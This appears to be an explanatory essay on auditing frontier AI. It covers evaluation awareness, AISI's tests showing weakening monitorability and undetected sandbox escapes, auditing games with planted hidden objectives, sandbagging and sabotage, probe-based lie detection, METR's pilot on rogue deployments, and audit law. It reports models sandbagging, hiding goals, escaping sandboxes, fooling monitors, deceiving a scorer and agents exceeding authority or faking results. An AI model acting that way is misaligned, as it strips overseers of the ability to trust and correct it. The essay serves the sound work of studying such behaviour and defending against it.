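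Researchers can also experiment on a model's internals, which they can't do by reading what it writes. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran its tests again. Misbehaviour became somewhat more common, which suggests that awareness had been improving the model's results. Similar tests could help settle the disagreement over the newer models, but they require white-box access, and suppressing a pattern may disturb other things the model does.

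If an auditor runs 300 tests of a model and sees no misbehaviour, the failure rate in tests like these is probably below 1%, by the rule of three. But if the model voiced suspicion of being tested in 96% of the runs, the results mostly show how it behaves when it suspects a test. Only 12 runs remain as evidence of how it behaves otherwise, and 12 runs without misbehaviour are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 12 runs without writing it down.

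How much this matters depends on how often the model is suspicious in real use. If it suspected a test nearly all the time, its good behaviour might continue after release for the same reason. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found its models voiced awareness of a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, which suggests that suspicion is far less frequent than that, at least at one company. This figure is only roughly comparable with the 96%, which covers suspicion of an alignment test in a different company's model.

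The 0.76% comes from real work, so a model's statement that it is in a simulation is weak evidence that it is in one. AISI recommends that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says nothing is real, because Mythos 5 said this while attacking a real person.

### AISI's reports on declining oversight

AISI had expected some of these problems. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit groups to describe how AI systems could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. In December, AISI followed this with measurements from its tests of new models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In that paper, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening,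 some faster than AISI had anticipated.

One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI tested this with mathematics problems that models had to answer without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. As models become able to work out more without writing, an auditor can infer less from the absence of a plan in a transcript.

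Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

In a third test, AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, the model escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unnamed newer model, so the rate has not risen steadily. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

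AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own. The decline affects auditors as well as monitors, because both work from the same transcripts. In July an investigator could find much of the explanation for the Hugging Face attack in what the agents wrote. If a model wrote down less of its reasoning, the investigator would have to rely more on controlled experiments, which require the developer to keep the model and let outsiders run it.

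## Experiments on auditors: planted flaws and varied access

When an audit finds nothing wrong, either the model is sound or the auditor has missed something, and with a real model nobody knows which. To measure how often a method misses faults, researchers test it on models whose faults they already know, usually because they planted them. They also need models without a planted fault to measure false alarms. If a method flags nine in ten faulty models and nine in ten sound ones, a flag doesn't help the auditor judge whether a model is faulty.

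### A hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and another team looks for it without knowing what it is. In the best-known game, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue high scores in training by illegitimate means, and then to conceal this objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. With only four teams, this is suggestive at best. The teams may also have differed in skill, and none could repeat the investigation once they knew the answer.

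AI agents can play the same auditing game repeatedly because each run starts without memory of earlier ones. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and inspecting its internals found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. The agent tended to stick with its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, since the researchers had also used this game to develop them.

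Tools for inspecting the model's internals and a search of the training data by meaning were key to winning. The failure of the team that could only query the model therefore suggests that auditors need access to the training data as well as the weights.

### AISI's game on deliberate underperformance

A model sandbags when it deliberately performs below its ability on a test. If it sandbags on a test of hacking skill, for example, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published the results of a game about detecting sandbagging, which it had adapted from cybersecurity exercises that pit attackers against defenders.

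In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers prove that the models still had the ability. One, Cedar, underperformed on many tests by imitating a much smaller model. The other, Oak, underperformed only on a hacking test. Its "password" was a list of available tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

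The other three models were sound, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. To make the third, Yew, look larger, the red team padded a copy of a small public model with layers that did nothing.

A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected Oak, which was sandbagging, but also suspected all three models that were not, and it recommended deploying only Cedar, the other sandbagger. It was 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging, although Yew was functionally identical to the team's trusted reference model. The padding had led the team to expect better performance from Yew.

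The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time it got two right, catching Cedar and clearing Maple, but it stopped suspecting Oak. Both scores are below the 2.5 that coin tosses would average, but with five models this means little, since coin tosses would get one or none right about 19% of the time.

| Method | What the auditor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
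| Transcript analysis | Looks for suspicious mistakes | Missed Cedar and raised false alarms |
| Prompting | Tries different instructions and looks for sudden improvement | Sound models often improved as much |
| User persona attacks | Has the model write the user's side of a chat, hoping it gives itself away | Unreliable |
| Deception probes | Looks for a pattern in the activations linked to dishonesty | Pointed to Cedar, but double negatives also set them off |
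| Sandbagging probes* | Looks for a pattern linked to underperformance | About as useful as deception probes |
| Fuzzing* | Adds random noise to the weights to see if scores rise | Weak and inconsistent signal |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Breaks activations down into readable features | Some suspicious features, but unclear whether they would have helped |
| Training on the same test | Trains the model on one correct answer | Restored both sandbaggers' performance, but some sound models improved too |
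| Training on a different test | Looks for improvement that carries over | Worked on Cedar but not Oak |
| Anti-refusal training | Trains the model to stop refusing requests | No improvement |

*The researchers tried these methods only after the game, when they knew the answers.

Training on a single correct answer works because one example is usually too little to teach a model a new skill, but enough to bring out one it already has. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking test. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, far more than the 13 points gained by using the password. The method therefore reveals sandbagging but can overestimate it. It also raised the score of Baobab, which was not sandbagging, by 10 points on a science test.

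Taylor and colleagues recommend using this training to remove possible sandbagging without first trying to prove it. That suits an auditor measuring how capable a model is, because an improvement is useful whatever its cause, but it doesn't show whether the model was hiding its ability. It is also impractical for tasks such as open-ended research, where nobody can write a reference answer.

### The games of 2026

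In January 2026, Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at the company, for instance by deleting data, and included two versions without that training. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. A human researcher then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would achieve this only 3% of the time.

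The agent's summary identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had detected clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when the agent averaged the scores and condensed thousands of transcripts into a report. The human found that sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

The game was also easy because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. One mentioned its "hidden goal" while reasoning about whether a request was a test, then refused the request. A model that behaved equally well when it suspected a test but didn't write down its reasons would have been much harder to catch.

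AuditBench, published the following month, covers models trained to conceal their behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of one language model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour either from documents describing it or from example conversations, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

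With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The success rate rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools for inspecting a model's internals helped only with the easiest models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession.

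This seems to contradict the earlier games, in which auditors with only queries did badly. Part of the explanation is that a tool helps only if the auditor uses it well. In one case, a tool revealed features about programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, yet the auditing agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, so a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence. How the audited model was trained matters too. The text-continuation tool did best on models trained on documents, perhaps because those models reproduced material like their training data. It gave little or no advantage on the models that were hardest to audit, which were trained on conversations.

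AuditBench also lets the agent make nine wrong guesses without penalty, which would be a serious weakness in a real audit. *Did you lie?* (2026) illustrates the danger of false alarms. It tested a range of models with 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B, the model from which AISI made Cedar and Oak, gave three false confessions. One was that it had been trained to imitate a weaker model on tests, which was true of Cedar but not of the original model.

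Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, counted false alarms directly. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability, then made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some added an implausible jump in risk at a certain age or blood pressure. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

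The language model also reported many other problems. The researchers could check 1,089 of these reports, and 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that the researchers could not find in the audited model at all. A simple script written for these three kinds of flaw found all 24, so the language model's advantage is that nobody has to specify the flaws in advance, although somebody has to check its reports.

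Queries worked well here because every flaw changed the model's predictions in ordinary use, and the models answered honestly. Cedar hid its ability in the situations the auditors were testing.

### Access, queries and the size of the probe

Each of these games compares a few auditors or tools. Goyal and colleagues instead varied three resources: access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and computing power. For each combination, they trained a probe, a small neural network that carries out the audit, and recorded how well it did. They used the probe's number of parameters, or adjustable values, as the measure of computing power.

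Access increased in steps. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's answer. It then received the raw scores or word probabilities behind that answer. Finally, it received activations from the hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output.

| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models |
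| Queries | 4 to 100 | 1 to 1,400 | 100 to 3,000 |
| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and probe size | Access to internals | The hidden layer nearest the output |

If two combinations give equally good audits, an auditor could accept either. The researchers connect such combinations with contour lines, like lines of equal height on a map. A company that refuses to reveal its model's internals might then offer more queries instead, if the contour lines for that task show that queries can make up the difference.

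### Fairness gaps

The fairness task was to estimate the demographic parity gap between two groups. An error of 0.10 means the estimate is wrong by ten percentage points. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Access to the model's internals adds little because the gap is a difference between average outputs. Sampling error limits how precisely the auditor can estimate it. Suppose a classifier approves about half of each group and the auditor subtracts one group's average from the other's. The standard error is about 50 percentage points with four queries, two per group, and about 10 with 100 queries.

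The benefit of a larger probe is less likely to carry over to real audits. In the main version of the experiment, 100 queries gave the probe 5,450 input numbers, so a probe with 10,000 parameters could have only two neurons in each layer. A network this small may struggle to learn a calculation that subtraction performs directly. The researchers tried three other ways of presenting the data and got similar results, but they acknowledge that a different audit method might do better with the same resources.

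### Substituted answers and fairwashing

The second task concerned a form of fairwashing. For example, an auditor might ask how a bank's model treats a certain applicant. The model rejects the applicant, but the bank reports the model's approval of a similar applicant instead. In the experiment, the reported answer always came from the closest available input that received the opposite answer with similar confidence.

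Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose three manipulated answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The manipulated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

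When the probe saw only predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. "Approve" is a plausible answer, and the auditor could tell that it was false only by already knowing how the model treats that applicant. Averaged over all query counts and probe sizes, the raw score then added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains details of the input that later layers discard, so the probe can detect that the calculation was about someone else.

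Even with these gains, full access gave an average AUROC of only about 0.69, so detection was possible but far from certain. About 100 queries per model gave most of the benefit of extra data, and a larger probe rarely helped.

The term "fairwashing" dates from 2019, when Aïvodji and colleagues showed that a company could explain an unfair model with a simple set of rules that imitates it closely but looks fairer. That year, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara showed how a company could publish a sample of its decisions that looks fair and random but is neither. A company can therefore manipulate the explanation, the data or, as here, the individual answers.

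Detection methods look for inconsistencies that the manipulation leaves behind. In 2022, Shamsabadi and colleagues proposed checking whether an explanation matches the model's decisions less accurately for some groups than for others. Bourrée and colleagues have studied a method that compares the answers a company gives an auditor with what ordinary users see on its platform. This method needs no access to the model's internals, so black-box auditors may still be able to catch substitution. The result of 0.50 applies to auditors whose only source is the company they are auditing.

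### Lies

The third task tested whether the probes could detect when a language model was lying. The transcripts came from four open-weight models (anyone can download their weights) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and judged the same statement correctly without that instruction. The probes received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

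| Transcripts | Without hidden layers | With one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

These are average AUROCs, and the first is calculated from the gain the researchers report for the extra transcripts. Access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts gave slightly better results than 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A false answer of "true" reads the same as an honest one, but the activations can contain information about how the model reached it.

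The value of access varied between models. With text alone, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, and full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. For Mistral, extra transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. A rule based on one of these models might therefore require too much or too little access for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With all the data and access available, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, the model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. In another, it gave such a user a different answer from its usual one. On this second kind, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance.

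More access sometimes worsened results, and so did more transcripts beyond about 560. This is probably because the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of being told to lie. That explanation fits the results for Llama, where performance fell least on a kind of lie that could also involve such instructions. AISI's deception probes had a similar problem, reacting to double negatives. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites further evidence, from Natarajan and colleagues, that probes generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

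By a rough calculation, a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 would wrongly flag about 5% of honest replies if the auditor set its threshold to catch 90% of lies. With an AUROC of 0.67, it would wrongly flag about 75%. This assumes that the scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width. Where lies are rare, even the better probe would raise mostly false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 replies were lies, it would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag over 5,000 honest replies.

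### How far the results carry

The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and 56 hidden neurons, and the researchers used synthetic data. Outputs should be enough to measure a fairness gap in a model of any size, because this follows from the definition of the gap. However, the exact number of queries that could replace a layer of access will probably vary with model size.

The query counts also exclude the training that the probes needed. A probe that estimated a new classifier's fairness gap from 100 queries had first trained on 1,155 other classifiers with known gaps. The probes that detected substituted answers had trained on about 1,050. An auditor examining one bank would not have hundreds of similar models with known answers. The published contour maps are also optimistic because they show the best of 64 runs for each combination, as judged on the test data. An auditor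 would have to choose a probe without knowing which would do best.

In the substitution task, the company was dishonest about the input but handed over real activations from the substitute. A more determined company might fabricate the activations too. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing an answer, because the fabricated activations would have to be consistent across many layers, but they didn't test it.

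Planted faults may also differ from accidental ones. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool that helps to find planted behaviour would help as much with natural behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting a behaviour through narrow training can leave readable traces in a model, which would make the games too easy. The games could also be too hard. AISI trained its sandbaggers directly to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it. A model that had to decide for itself when to underperform might write its plan in its chain of thought, where an auditor could read it.

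## Audits of frontier AI companies: access, independence and assurance levels

Auditors in an auditing game know which models to examine, but at a real AI company they first have to find out which models exist, who uses them and whether the company has left any out. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that outsiders audit whole companies rather than single models. The proposal covers "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the most capable.

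Brundage leads AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes such audits. Other contributors work for organisations that test AI models or insure against their failures, including METR, Apollo Research and AI Underwriting Company. These organisations could gain work if such audits became common, so they have a stake in the proposal too.

### Why audit a whole company

An accurate audit of one model can still give a false picture of the company. A developer usually has many versions of its models, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An internal research model ran most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so an audit of only OpenAI's public products could have missed that model.

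The risk also changes if a developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit, even if the model stays the same. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may help with it piece by piece across several. A company with a secure public product may still guard its weights poorly, and a thief could then run the model without the filters the auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and under what pressure. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harm from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. Wider social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, would be out of scope.

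### The four assurance levels

The proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), which indicates how much confidence an audit can support. A high AAL does not mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could conclude | Treatment of deception by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
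| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, its chain of thought, some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Takes the company's statements largely on trust |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs, incident records, interviews across departments | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules | Checks samples, but assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
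| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Detects most concealment, but not sabotaged monitoring or collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying to cheat | Aims to detect deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs |

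An AAL-1 auditor mostly relies on what the company says, while an AAL-2 auditor gathers direct evidence. For example, an AAL-2 auditor checks that the audited model is the one customers use. The auditor can do this by sending the same prompts many times to the audited model and to the customer version, then comparing how often each answer comes up.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 immediately for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-2 could be achieved by mid-2026. They described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible, but gave early and late 2027, respectively, as possible dates if significant investment began soon. By their loose estimates, an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

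One obstacle to the higher levels is compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its chips. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose its records account for 69 million of them. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the other three million chip-hours represent about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is too few for a training run at the 10²⁶-operation threshold in California's law on frontier models, but easily enough for a short run that removes the safeguards from an existing model. To rule out the short run, an auditor has to account for almost every chip-hour, which is why AAL-4 calls for checks on the hardware itself.

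The assurance levels mostly describe protection against deception by the company and offer less protection against deception by a model. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, the auditors misjudged most of the models despite having access to their internals. An auditor could have excellent evidence that a company has no secret training runs but poor evidence about whether its known models are hiding something. A single grade for the whole audit would obscure that difference, so auditors should grade each conclusion separately.

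### METR's pilot at four companies

In February and March 2026, METR piloted an assessment of whether the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how staff used the models.

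METR first assessed the agents' abilities using six sets of standard tests and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent.

To judge whether agents would try anything harmful, METR collected real incidents from public documents, the companies' private reports and its own tests. The Decoder reports 44 incidents, including sandbox escapes, invented results and attempts by agents to hide what they had done. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task, or to look as if they had. It knew of no case outside an artificial scenario in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

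The third part of the assessment examined whether the companies' safeguards would stop a harmful attempt. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes. If the monitors had been able to read those notes, as they can read an agent's chain of thought, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitors.

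That conclusion depends on models needing to write down their plans. The UK AI Security Institute's tests in December suggest that this need is weakening, so the result from March may not hold for newer models. The researcher also tested only some of Anthropic's systems, and METR reports no equivalent test at the other three companies.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

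The Hugging Face break-in followed in July. It doesn't contradict METR's reassuring finding, which assumed that the company was actively investigating, because OpenAI was not investigating for most of the break-in. The finding's practical value therefore depends on how quickly companies notice that they have something to investigate.

The count of 44 incidents does not show how often incidents occur, because METR did not know how many the companies had missed, and a company that monitors its agents closely will find more. METR also relied on company statements for some important points, such as that the developers had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, the pilot was broader than AAL-1 because it covered several companies and their internal models, but like AAL-1, it relied on what companies say.

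METR argues that assessing a company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing each model on release. This makes sense for misalignment, because a company's staff may use a model for months before the public can.

### What the companies want from outsiders

In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, set out a narrower role for outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments*. They would confirm the developer's results, test its claims by different methods, and supply expertise it lacks, for instance in biological weapons. Their work would complement the developer's internal safety work but not replace it, and the developer would decide when to bring them in and how deep their assessments go.

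Few outside organisations can do this testing well, their methods vary, and repeating a full set of tests is expensive. The Forum suggests that assessors usually repeat only results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a danger threshold. For example, a second opinion is worth more for a model that falls just short of a threshold for automating AI research than for one that is nowhere near it.

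The weakness is that the developer chooses which claims the outsider checks. It can honestly choose the claims it considers most important and still overlook the system that causes trouble. The Forum's report also says it does not cover broader auditing practices, so it does not answer the argument for auditing whole companies.

### Who controls the audit

Calling an auditor "independent" can hide several kinds of dependence. The company may control any of these powers:

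| Power | Risk if the company holds it | Safeguard that Brundage and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | It shops for a lenient one | Accredited auditors and standard contracts |
| Paying | The auditor wants the next contract | Payment from another source, required at AAL-3 |
| Setting the scope | It leaves out weak areas | The auditor can extend the scope during the audit |
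| Approving publication | It removes unwelcome findings | The auditor confirms that the public summary is fair, and an arbitrator settles disputes |
| Ending access | It punishes criticism | The auditor draws adverse conclusions from an unjustified refusal |

METR is more independent of AI companies in some respects than in others. It is funded by donations, has not accepted money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But refusing fees does little to reduce its dependence on the companies for computing and access. It uses significant amounts of free computing credit from them and, as in its August investigation, can examine internal models and records only on terms they accept.

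Auditors who do charge fees will find it difficult to avoid depending on one client in such a small industry. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of annual fees. A firm that earned equal fees from frontier AI companies alone would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. METR's pilot had four companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work. They also wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors. One possibility is for a public body to hire auditors with money from a levy on developers, so that companies would neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly.

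A government could instead do the audits itself. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to recruit enough experts and keep up with the technology. The UK AI Security Institute's work shows that a government body can run technically demanding tests. The institute doesn't need a company's fees, but it may still need the company's permission, which it did not have before the release of Mythos 5.1.

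The auditors also need oversight. The proposal's model is the US body that inspects the auditors of listed companies. Congress created that body after accounting scandals such as Enron's. An equivalent for AI could have a second team repeat part of an audit with the same access, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law suggests that an audit requirement without such checks would achieve little.

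### Secrets, security and privacy

AI companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Weights can be very expensive to produce, and a company cannot recall them once they leak. Thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. An auditor who works for several rivals could carry ideas between them. Training data and logs may contain personal information, and export controls can stop foreign nationals from seeing some technical details. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants assessors to receive the minimum information necessary, and only after showing that they can protect it.

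Other industries handle similar problems by controlling where outsiders work and what they can take away. In a merger, a "clean team" may study a rival's confidential records if its members stay out of commercial decisions. An AI auditor could likewise read records at the company's offices, or the company could divide sensitive material among several auditors so that none sees all of it.

METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes one assessor's safeguards. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its answers. METR teaches staff not to reveal secrets by elimination, since saying that METR lacks access to one company's model may suggest which company's model it does have. It also tells them not to bet on prediction markets about subjects where they may have inside knowledge.

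However, secrecy has a downside for the public. Under METR's policy, staff may not use private information to comment on AI companies, even in general terms, except in official communications. A researcher who has seen weak safeguards at a company therefore can't informally contradict its public claims, which makes the right to publish a formal finding more important.

The auditor's test questions need protection from the company as well. Secure hardware may eventually let an auditor's software test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. By the start of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried this only with small systems that were not in real use.

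These arguments justify different restrictions for different kinds of evidence. A company has good reason to keep its weights on its own machines and let the auditor run tests there, but much less reason to withhold the minutes of a safety meeting from an auditor who will read them at the company's office. Where the concern is personal data, the auditor can often work with totals, as the reporters did in Amsterdam.

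### Embedded auditors or many outsiders

The Assure Act, a bill in California, would put outside auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). An embedded auditor can see which warnings staff ignore and which models they use before release. In three weeks at Anthropic, METR found weaknesses in monitoring software that no customer could have tested.

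The alternative is to give many outsiders limited access. They would bring more varied methods, and a company could not silence all of them by ending its relationship with one. Whether having more outsiders makes up for their limited access depends on the fault. If ten outsiders each have an independent 20% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But if the fault is in an internal model that outsiders can't reach, adding more of them won't help. In practice, outsiders with the same limited access also tend to run similar tests, so their chances of finding a fault are not independent.

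Embedded auditors who work alongside a company's staff for years may come to share its assumptions or hope for a job there. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, in either direction. They also cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning about regulators who defer too much to the companies they oversee.

Many outsiders are well placed to find ways of misusing a public product, because the attackers they imitate have the same access. But only an auditor embedded in the company can check its internal models, security and decision-making. That auditor would be more credible if a second team, chosen separately, sometimes repeated the work.

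### What the law requires

Illinois was the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI developers. Its governor signed the law in July 2026, and the annual audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

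The developer hires the auditor to check its own compliance. Two of the problems above therefore remain, since the developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit. Compliance may also require little. Brundage and colleagues note that existing laws mostly require developers to have safety policies but set few standards for what the policies must achieve. A developer that followed a weak policy could therefore pass.

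California and New York have similar laws without the audit. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they may answer that none were. It also requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. As passed in 2025, the law counts only these events:

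- Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

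The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so only the last item could plausibly apply. The agents did try to deceive the scorer they believed was checking their work. But a developer could argue that a test's scorer is not one of its controls, or that the incident did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in might therefore not be reportable, even though hundreds of AI agents carried it out against another company.

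New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the amended act follows the same template as California's law, and Illinois closely copied the definitions and thresholds of both. A gap in California's definitions is therefore likely to recur elsewhere. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that how California implements its law matters well beyond the state.

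The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on both points. Signing is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Serious cybersecurity breaches count even if nobody is hurt. But the code asks for evaluations of models, which cover less than an audit of the company would.

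In the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports nationally, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors want uniform standards instead of differing state rules, so the bill could displace some state laws. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. California's Assure Act would extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

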